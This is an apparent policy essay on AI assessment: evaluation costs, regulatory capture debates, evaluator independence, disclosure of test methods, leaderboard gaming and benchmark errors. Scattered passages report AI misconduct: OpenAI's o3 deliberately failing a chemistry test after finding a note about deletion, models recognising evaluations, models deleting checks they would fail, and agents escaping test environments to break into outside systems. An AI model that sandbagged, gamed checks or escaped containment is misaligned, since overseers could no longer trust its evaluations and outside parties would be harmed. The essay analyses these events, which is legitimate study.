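A private evaluator might own the only test that a regulator accepts. Every developer would then have to buy a licence at the owner's price, and a company that failed might never learn which tasks its model got wrong. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, a dominant company can buy a supplier that its rivals depend on and charge them more, giving up some of the supplier's profit in return for higher prices in its own market. A large developer with a stake in the test's owner would have the same incentive to make the test more expensive for its rivals.

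None of the laws described above requires developers to use a particular private test, so such a requirement is still hypothetical. Problems with existing tests show why a company might need to challenge one. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes several in public benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. In one customer-service test, a program that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. One team ran identical tasks with different software supporting the models and found that the cost varied by a factor of 33.

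Outsiders could find these flaws because they could examine the tests. A small developer with a licence to a secret test would have to trust the test's owner, while a large developer might have seen enough versions to understand how the owner scored it. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft audit and take unresolved disputes to arbitration. Both would help a newcomer, provided it had the time and access to enough of the evidence to argue its case.

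### Standards that describe somebody else's company

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz give the example of a building code that bans a substitute product. A builder that never used the substitute pays nothing, while one that relied on it has to change how it works. An AI standard might similarly require a safety committee, a separate team of testers and continuous monitoring of how customers use the model. A large developer that sells access to its models over the internet may already have all three, but a company with 12 engineers would have to create them.

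Some developers could not meet certain requirements however much they spent. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists monitoring for illicit use among the safeguards that a frontier developer should adopt, but notes that it is often infeasible for developers of open models. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Ball does not know how to resolve this. A standard that required monitoring might make the public safer, but it would also favour companies that keep their models on their own servers.

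European standards committees are already writing rules like these. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) reports on a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which interviewed 23 European AI providers, including the model developer Mistral. The study describes an "imbalance of participation and influence" in the committees and high annual compliance costs. According to the study, companies would have about six months to implement the standards but would need at least twelve. A trade association and an institute with ties to a venture capital firm have an interest in lighter rules, and interviews cannot establish that large companies changed any standard. But the complaint is plausible, because small companies have fewer engineers to spare for committee work.

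Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier audits exist yet. They expect auditors to draw partly on industry best practice and companies' own commitments, and they warn against locking in immature methods. An audit that only checks whether a company keeps its own promises, as the FRONTIER Act would require of large developers, avoids imposing one company's habits on another, but a company can promise very little.

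### What AI assessments cost

The most detailed cost estimates for AI assessment come from the European Commission's study for the AI Act. The researchers estimated how long each task would take, multiplied the hours by standard labour costs, and checked the results with experts and industry. For an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop, they put the cost of meeting the requirements on data, record keeping, user information, human oversight and accuracy at €29,277, about 17 percent of the development cost. A type examination, in which a notified body examines the product itself, would add an average of €16,800 to €23,000.

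The alternative was certification through a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that governs how a company designs and checks its products. Setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. That is more than it costs to develop the product. A company with ten products could spread the initial cost across them, at €19,300 to €33,000 each.

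These figures caused a public dispute. Mueller (2021) claimed in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. He put the cost to a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act.

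CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misread its study. He seemed to have applied the 17 percent to all spending on AI, although CEPS had assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the full 17 percent applied only to companies that did none of the required work already. CEPS called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration. The €400,000 appeared to be the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system plus one year's maintenance, and only a company without such a system would pay that much.

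CEPS is right about the total, but the €400,000 is more relevant to entrenchment. Commission staff thought it "misleading" to count the cost of a quality management system because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). New companies are the least likely to have one, so the average cost across the industry can be modest while the cost to a start-up is close to Mueller's figure. All of these estimates were made before the Act became law, and they exclude the cost of outside lawyers and consultants.

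*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents built on nine models, using nine public benchmarks that covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or roughly $500 for each model on each benchmark.

That pays for a single measurement, and agents often succeed once and then fail at the same task. On one benchmark, an agent's score fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* extrapolates that repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. The article also estimates, from reported usage and assumed computing prices, that one evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

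Running public benchmarks is the cheap part of an assessment. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities also have to build new tests, hire specialists and inspect safeguards. Some have reduced their costs with help from developers, such as the free model credits METR has accepted. None of the figures above covers a full audit of a frontier developer, so the $2 million in the worked example is an assumption.

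| What the money buys | Cost | Status of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type examination of one high-risk AI product | €16,800–23,000 | Estimate | European Commission |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year | Estimate | European Commission |
| Nine agent benchmarks on nine models, one run each | About $40,000 | Money spent | Kapoor and colleagues |
| The same benchmarks, eight runs each | About $320,000 | Extrapolation | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
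| One PaperBench evaluation | About $9,500 | Calculated from usage and prices | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

### What happened after the GDPR

Cost figures cannot show whether a rule changes which companies win customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers better evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date. These vendors supply services such as advertising and traffic measurement, and many handle visitors' personal data.

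One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU, and they were more likely to drop smaller vendors than the biggest ones. As a result, Johnson and colleagues found, concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data, which supports the view that the law caused it. In a 2020 draft, Johnson and colleagues traced the increase to websites' choice of vendors and to the larger relative shares of vendors owned by Facebook and Google, and found that requests for users' consent did not explain it.

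In a working-paper version, Johnson and colleagues reported that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, about seven months after enforcement began. Concentration remained higher, however, among advertising vendors, the group that regulators scrutinised most.

The GDPR does not require vendors to pass an outside assessment, so the study provides little evidence about fees or queues. But it suggests that rules can also favour large companies through customers' choices of supplier. The websites had to decide which suppliers to trust under a new law, and they kept the large ones. A hospital or bank that had to answer for its AI supplier's compliance might do the same, even if every supplier could easily afford an assessment. The persistent effect in advertising also suggests that strict enforcement could make the advantage last longer, though this evidence comes from only one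 category of vendor.

### Why the effect might be small, or even help newcomers

A trusted assessment could instead help small developers by reassuring customers. Suppose a hospital would pay $100 per user for a model it knew to be safe and $20 for one it knew to be unsafe. If it thinks an unknown company's model is equally likely to be either, it might offer $60. A credible certificate would let a start-up with a safe model charge $100. A famous developer would gain less, because the hospital already trusts it.

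The OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026) makes the related argument that reliable and standardised evaluation could lower barriers for new companies, partly by letting them use the same results in several countries. It offers no data to support this. The benefit also depends on how many users a company has. In the hospital example, the certificate is worth $40 per user, so a start-up would need 50,000 users to recover a $2 million fee.

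This argument supports voluntary certificates more than compulsory ones. A start-up that expected to gain from a certificate could buy one anyway, and only a mandate would make the others pay for one. Under Ball's voluntary scheme, developers could choose among several private certifiers authorised by government, and in return they would receive protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A mandate, however, would cover the companies with the worst models, which could stay out of a voluntary scheme. Customers might also find a single required assessment easier to recognise than a dozen competing labels.

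The other main objection is that the fee hardly matters compared with the cost of training a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives an estimate of $41 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million and that the next generation would cost around $1 billion. A $2 million assessment would be about 5 percent of GPT-4's training cost and 0.2 percent of a $1 billion run. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for large companies, $1 billion over three years, would spend 0.6 percent of that amount on annual $2 million audits.

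Fees alone are therefore unlikely to keep a serious competitor away from the frontier today. The argument weakens if the rules come to cover cheaper models. Ball expects any fixed threshold at the frontier to eventually cover smaller companies, some of which may be unable to comply. If a covered model cost only $4 million to train, the same assessment would add 50% to that cost. For some specialised scientific models, evaluation already costs more than training, though the sums are only a few thousand dollars.

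Training costs also make delay more expensive. Suppose a challenger has just spent $500 million on a model and is spending $20 million a month on staff and computing. Waiting nine months for an evaluator would cost it $180 million, 90 times the $2 million fee, and its competitors might release something better in the meantime. Exempting small developers would not help a challenger of that size, and subsidizing the fee would not shorten the wait.

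## How much influence do AI companies have over how they are assessed?

Researchers have documented many of the ways AI companies can influence the rules on assessment. There is much less evidence that companies have deliberately used them to produce rules that harm the public, which Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires.

The history of California's SB 53 shows how hard it is to establish regulatory capture. When legislators dropped independent audits from the bill, they changed policy and saved money for the companies that would have paid for them. To call that capture, a critic would need evidence that the audits would have done more good than harm, even though nobody had yet agreed detailed criteria for auditing a frontier developer. The critic would also need to know who opposed the audits, and whether legislators gave way to those opponents or came to doubt that there would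 be enough competent auditors.

### What policy experts see

Much lobbying happens in private, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked people who work close to it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, mostly with Americans, who included congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most for AI and whether any were missing.

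| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies publish their own safety policies, which then frame the debate about regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research that also depends on them for computing power |
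| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to famous technology executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

Agenda-setting bears most directly on assessment. The experts pointed to Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to match safeguards to what the company's models could do, and to the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House that year. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act similarly rely on safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. But companies were not the only source of the idea. METR says it prototyped a way for developers to scale their safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers then adopted policies built on it. Legislators may have copied the companies, or they may have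 liked an approach that a nonprofit had helped to design.

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, but the majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet turned their products into a successful business and so had little to protect. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs. The leading developers have since built large businesses, so the first argument is weaker now than in early 2024.

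The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, but they don't measure how far it changed any policy. The experts also chose from a list the researchers gave them. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through referrals, and most of the laws in question did not exist yet. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which is a problem for Carpenter and Moss's test. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but others mentioned innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. An expert who put innovation first might see the loss of SB 53's audits as a gain for the public.

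Lobbying records give firmer numbers, though they measure access rather than results. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, when there were 120 percent more of them than in 2022. In Brussels, 77 percent of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry.

### Counting capture in news reports

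In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count signs of capture directly. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. The categories are direct influence on policy (such as lobbying and donations), conflicts of interest (such as officials moving to companies), market power (such as companies setting standards among themselves), evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

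They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set of 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 came from Reuters. A Google News search for articles on AI policy published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025 returned 24,629 results, of which 683 were Reuters articles with relevant words in the title. They chose 181 of these by hand and sampled 75.

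Two trained coders read each article separately. They identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms in 44 and none of the same in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. In one case, a coder classed a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the German government. The team narrowed that category to explicit threats and dropped the label. Because the coders disagreed so often, the final numbers depend heavily on these discussions.

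The final count was 249 instances of capture, and all but 11 of the articles contained at least one. Influence over public debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The movement of officials between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the forum articles and 5 percent of the Reuters articles. The forum's members had been looking for capture, so their articles contained more of it.

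Several of the 27 mechanisms, such as ignoring copyright law and exaggerating what a product can do, would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test because they need not involve any change in policy. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but their count cannot support that claim, and they say that they did not set out to measure its extent. Their findings on the arguments that accompany capture are more useful. The two most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 percent of the articles, and that it is red tape, in 15 percent. Both are arguments for less regulation, which fits what the interviewees feared.

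### Who writes the tests and standards

Companies can also shape assessment without lobbying. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that make and sell AI also design and promote many of the evaluations governments want to use to govern it. A company can use the same score as an advertisement, as evidence of safety and as an argument against regulation.

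Abdu and Jacobs mainly argue that calling AI evaluations "standards" makes them look neutral and moves authority from specialists in fields such as consumer protection and civil rights to AI experts. The American standards agency, NIST, defines a standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised professional body typically approves. Many AI evaluations have had no such agreement or approval. For example, if a developer publishes 500 questions about dangerous chemicals and an agency adopts them as its test, the developer's engineers have decided which chemicals matter and what counts as a dangerous answer, without input from toxicologists or rival developers.

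They accept that standards and evaluations have long gone together in other technical fields. Their essay explains how a company's choices could end up in policy, but it does not show that a particular test has made the public less safe. A company's intent would also be hard to establish, since it may publish a test simply because nobody else has written one.

Formal standards bodies allow wider participation in principle, but companies can afford to send more people than other participants can. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. In the EU, makers of biometric systems can avoid assessment by a notified body if they fully apply the harmonised standards, so a lenient standard would also reduce the number of outside assessments.

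Some of the most specific allegations also come from Europe. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group concluded that technology companies had reduced safety obligations in EU law and won exemptions for key AI products. Birhane and colleagues also say that industry took part in drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and that successive drafts weakened it until its human rights protections were optional. This is closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because critics can point to protections that disappeared between drafts. But some European governments wanted lighter rules for their own reasons. Birhane and colleagues mention German officials who wanted their country to stay attractive to technology companies.

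Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in the company. Two of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that he had lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the AI Act. The intent is easier to see here than the effect, since the final Act still covers any general-purpose model above its compute threshold, whatever the developer's size.

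### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's accusation

The best-known accusation of capture in AI is aimed at Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, said that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks was still making the charge the following summer (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

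In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked other companies, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. He proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work in a developer's offices with much the same access as its staff, and named METR as a suitable organisation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment within a day. Amodei also wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he argued that regulation was the most effective way to slow development because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate.

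Sacks replied on 13 September in a post on X, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission, and that he would support them in doing so. He objected to suspending antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", to replacing product liability with an approval process, and to using their preferred evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. If they insisted on regulation first, he would regard the proposal as "another bid for regulatory capture".

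The disagreement depends partly on how far ahead the two companies are. If their lead is long and growing, as Sacks says, they could pause alone without losing it. Erick Erickson, in a Townhall column supporting Sacks, puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right and competitors kept going at the same speed, a leading company that paused alone for six months would fall about two months behind. Even a company with no wish to harm its competitors would then have a reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

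Erickson says he asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, to assemble the argument, and that it wrote nearly all of the column. The column argues that a company like Anthropic would prefer audits to liability, because audits are a fixed cost and liability grows with what a product does. It also quotes Amodei's remark that government involvement would be helpful "for antitrust reasons". Both points are consistent with a bid for protection. But competitors who discuss slowing down together would need legal cover whatever their motives, and audits need not replace liability, as they do not under SB 813.

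The column is also wrong about how size thresholds usually work. It says that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size and start-ups would not. But the American laws so far exempt developers below the threshold from the main duties, so most start-ups would not have to meet them. The argument is stronger for a well-funded challenger that has just grown large enough to be covered.

Sacks's accusation does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because no law has adopted Amodei's proposal and so policy has not changed. An attempt at capture can fail, but some people may still reasonably want to stop it early. Accusers can have interests too, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations of capture would help their own businesses. They cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped to legitimise deregulating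 the taxi and ride-hailing trade.

### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

Sacks also said that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it is funded by donations and has accepted no money from AI companies, although these companies give it a lot of free access to their models. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, but its rules used to be looser. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In the same post, she admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

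METR's published summary of its funding rules mentions companies and their employees, but not shareholders. METR lists among its sources of support recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which, according to Erickson, directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. METR's own account therefore supports part of what Sacks said about investors.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim by the writer Kevin Bass about Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Bass argues that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos says it has not checked this. Neither body appears on METR's list, but the list ends with "many others", so it does not rule them out. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely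 in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving says they did not go to his organisation.

Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had donated up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If a damaging report reduced that valuation by 1 percent, the holding would lose more than $70 million, about as much as the $71 million in new funding commitments that METR announced over six months. A donor with such a holding would have a reason to prefer a mild report, but a critic would have to compare METR's findings with those of evaluators without such donors to show that METR had written one.

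Personal ties are easier to confirm but harder to interpret. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, repeats a New York Post report that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei's former housemate and OpenAI colleague. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. People with such close ties may come to see risks in the same way, which is the cultural capture that Kwak described. This can happen without anyone giving instructions, so it is hard to reconcile with a test that requires intent.

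METR's work offers some evidence against strong company influence. It reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating AI research. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update anticipated. An evaluator that merely endorsed the company's text would not have needed to do this. However, a reviewer can be strict about details and still too generous in its conclusion. In September, at Anthropic's invitation, METR also began an eight-week investigation of four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems.

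Anthropic's choice of assessors matters at least as much as METR's donors. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, a much more direct financial tie than any alleged against METR. Anthropic also declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). This broke no rule, because the institute cannot compel a test. When assessment is voluntary, a developer can avoid an evaluator instead of trying to capture it.

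### Capture that loosens rules

AI companies have opposed binding rules at least as visibly as they have supported them. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open models and raising its compute thresholds. One congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues point to a political fund, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

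A company can even weaken regulation by supporting a new law. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 million a year on assessments in each of three states, or $4.5 million in total. If a federal law replaced them with a single $2 million annual audit, the developer could campaign for regulation and save $2.5 million a year. The law might still be good policy, since one thorough audit could be better than three overlapping ones, but the public would lose out if the federal audit were much weaker.

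Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, later leaked, that was a variation on the FRONTIER Act and would have overridden much state law. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges it stronger than the Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says the bill would have made it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. He also says that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker safety framework that supplements its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If so, an audit against the weaker framework could miss risks that an audit against the scaling policy would catch.

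Amodei answered by listing decisions he presented as evidence of good faith, including supporting SB 53, delaying a model's release and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. thezvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these decisions, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, because companies may have other reasons to want the rule. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that some companies may genuinely care about public safety, or want rules that do not keep changing. Others may want to embarrass a competitor, or to turn their existing practices into law, so that only their competitors have to spend more to comply. Only this last motive is close to the strategy of raising rivals' costs, and even then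 the practices might be worth requiring. A law making seat belts compulsory benefits car makers that already fit them, but it also protects passengers.

Industries that could lose business to AI may also try to influence how it is assessed. Ball expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from lawyers, health care, education, finance and the media. Law firms, for instance, might press for a test that an AI system could pass only by matching a qualified lawyer at every task, even if clients would be well served by one that could draft a simple will.

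To tell these motives apart, investigators need to know what a company asked for in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. Draft bills, marked-up amendments and meeting records would show which provisions a company tried to add or remove. Anthropic's draft became public only through a leak.

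## Can assessment methods be open without making the tests useless?

An evaluator can publish almost everything about a test except its questions without spoiling it. Publishing the questions would let developers train their models on the answers, and some questions describe how to make weapons or break into computers. But if no outsider sees the questions, wrong official answers and questions that favour the company that paid for the test can go unnoticed for a long time. Both problems have appeared in well-known AI tests since 2024.

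### What an evaluator could publish

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks to find out whether it can break into computer networks.

The standard states what the evaluator wants to learn and which result counts as dangerous, such as breaking into 20 of the 100 networks. Publishing it helps small developers most, because they are less likely to know someone at the regulator to ask. It also lets researchers check whether the test supports the conclusion. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) discusses GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. It argues that a high score shows that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but doesn't support some developers' claim that the model can reason like a graduate in general. The risk of publishing a standard is that it gives developers, and perhaps the models themselves,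 a score to stay below. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 found a hidden note saying that models with high scores on a chemistry test would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed.

A test's protocol specifies the tasks, their wording, the number of attempts allowed and the scoring method. Other evaluators need the protocol to repeat the test, and developers need it to check that their competitors got the same treatment. But some protocols include ways of getting past a model's safeguards. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, warns that publishing these would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Later models might also learn a published protocol from their training data and recognise the test. Keeping protocols secret would not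 entirely prevent this, because models also use other clues to recognise tests. O'Brien reports that one leading model of early 2026 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time.

A published protocol is also of little use to someone who is not allowed to run the test. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up whose draft licence barred a law school from any "test or review" of its product. The restriction was removed only after last-minute negotiations.

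Scoring code turns a model's output into a pass or a fail. If the code is public, programmers may find mistakes in it, such as a rule that gives credit for doing nothing, but a developer could also use it to train a model to pass without doing the task. Models sometimes find such shortcuts by themselves, for instance by deleting a check they would fail. Evaluators can reduce the risk by publishing the code without the answers.

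Model settings include the version tested, how long it could reason, whether its safeguards were on and what software it could use. Customers need to know them because the cheaper version they buy may perform worse than the one that earned the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's account of how it runs a well-known coding test, shows that settings can change scores significantly. Scores rose in February 2026 when Epoch upgraded the software around the models and raised its limits. Publishing settings does little harm, though a developer may want to keep some details of an unreleased model private.

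Error margins show how far a score might be from the model's true ability. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent. A second model that scored 87 would not be clearly better. If a law set the danger level at 80, the evaluator could not be confident that the first model was above it. Using four times as many questions would halve the margin. Publishing the margin does not make the test less useful, because nobody can train a model on it.

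Raw results are the full record of what the model received and what it did. Researchers can use them to find out whether a model cheated, misunderstood the task or refused to try, which a percentage score doesn't show. But the record usually includes the questions and, in a test of dangerous abilities, may include working instructions for causing harm, so it needs about as much protection as the questions.

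If test questions are public, specialists can correct wrong answers, competitors can complain about bias and small developers can practise. Developers can also train on the questions, sometimes by accident when their software collects text from the internet. ISED recommends keeping some questions secret and comparing scores on the two sets. If a model gets 90 percent on the published questions and 60 percent on equally hard secret ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. ISED adds that a small secret set may not be enough, since developers can generate similar questions from the published ones and train on those. Evaluators have not agreed how many questions to keep secret. For questions about weapons, ISED suggests publishing how experts wrote and checked them, perhaps with invented examples.

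### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, had published much of its method but left out something important. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51 percent.

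LMArena's operators wrote in their *Chatbot Arena Policy* that they had released their ranking code and some of their data, so that "anyone can audit our leaderboard". Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited it in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about two million votes. They had learned from the operators that some developers were testing several unnamed versions of a model and publishing the score of only one. To find out how common this was, they collected about 5,800 more votes from the site between January and March 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, Google had tested 10, and academic laboratories had tested none.

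Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of several scores will on average be too high. If equally good versions of a model have scores that vary around the true value with a standard deviation of σ, the best of ten will be about 1.5σ too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2σ. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

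The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues report their simulation result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that they chose σ arbitrarily, and that a larger σ produces a larger gain regardless of what happens on the site. It estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new users vote. An 11-point gain would not lift a weak model to the top, but it could move one up a few places where scores are close. LMArena also correctly points out that the identical copies' error margins overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

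Singh and colleagues also found that some developers received far more data than others. Through votes on their models, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 percent. On some days, one model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of votes. The highest figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3 percent. The operators had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models but listed only 47 as retired.

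This data can be useful for training. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment still suggests that a developer can raise a model's score on one kind of test without making the model better overall.

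The operators rejected the charge of favouritism. They said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that they had helped Cohere with nine such tests in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Cohere develops AI models that appear on the site, and several of its employees helped write *The Leaderboard Illusion*, so both sides had something to gain. The two sides also appeared to disagree about the share of open models, but mostly because they defined "open" differently. LMArena put the share at 40.9 percent and accused its critics of putting it at 8.8 percent, a figure that covers only models whose developers release everything needed to rebuild them. Singh and colleagues' own total is 38.6 percent when open-weight models are included.

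The site has since changed its rules. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, openly allows every developer to test several versions before release. Arena marks the scores from these tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it promises to publish a list of retired models. But developers can still withdraw an unreleased model and keep its score private, and the policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a cap of perhaps three versions at a time. More small developers now know they can test privately, but a company that can afford 27 versions still has more chances at a high score than one that can afford two.

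### Errors in public coding tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real open-source projects. In each task, a model is given a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes every hidden test.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after software engineers had screened 1,699 earlier tasks, with three reviewing each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the whole test. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent. In one task, the checks required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would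 fail.

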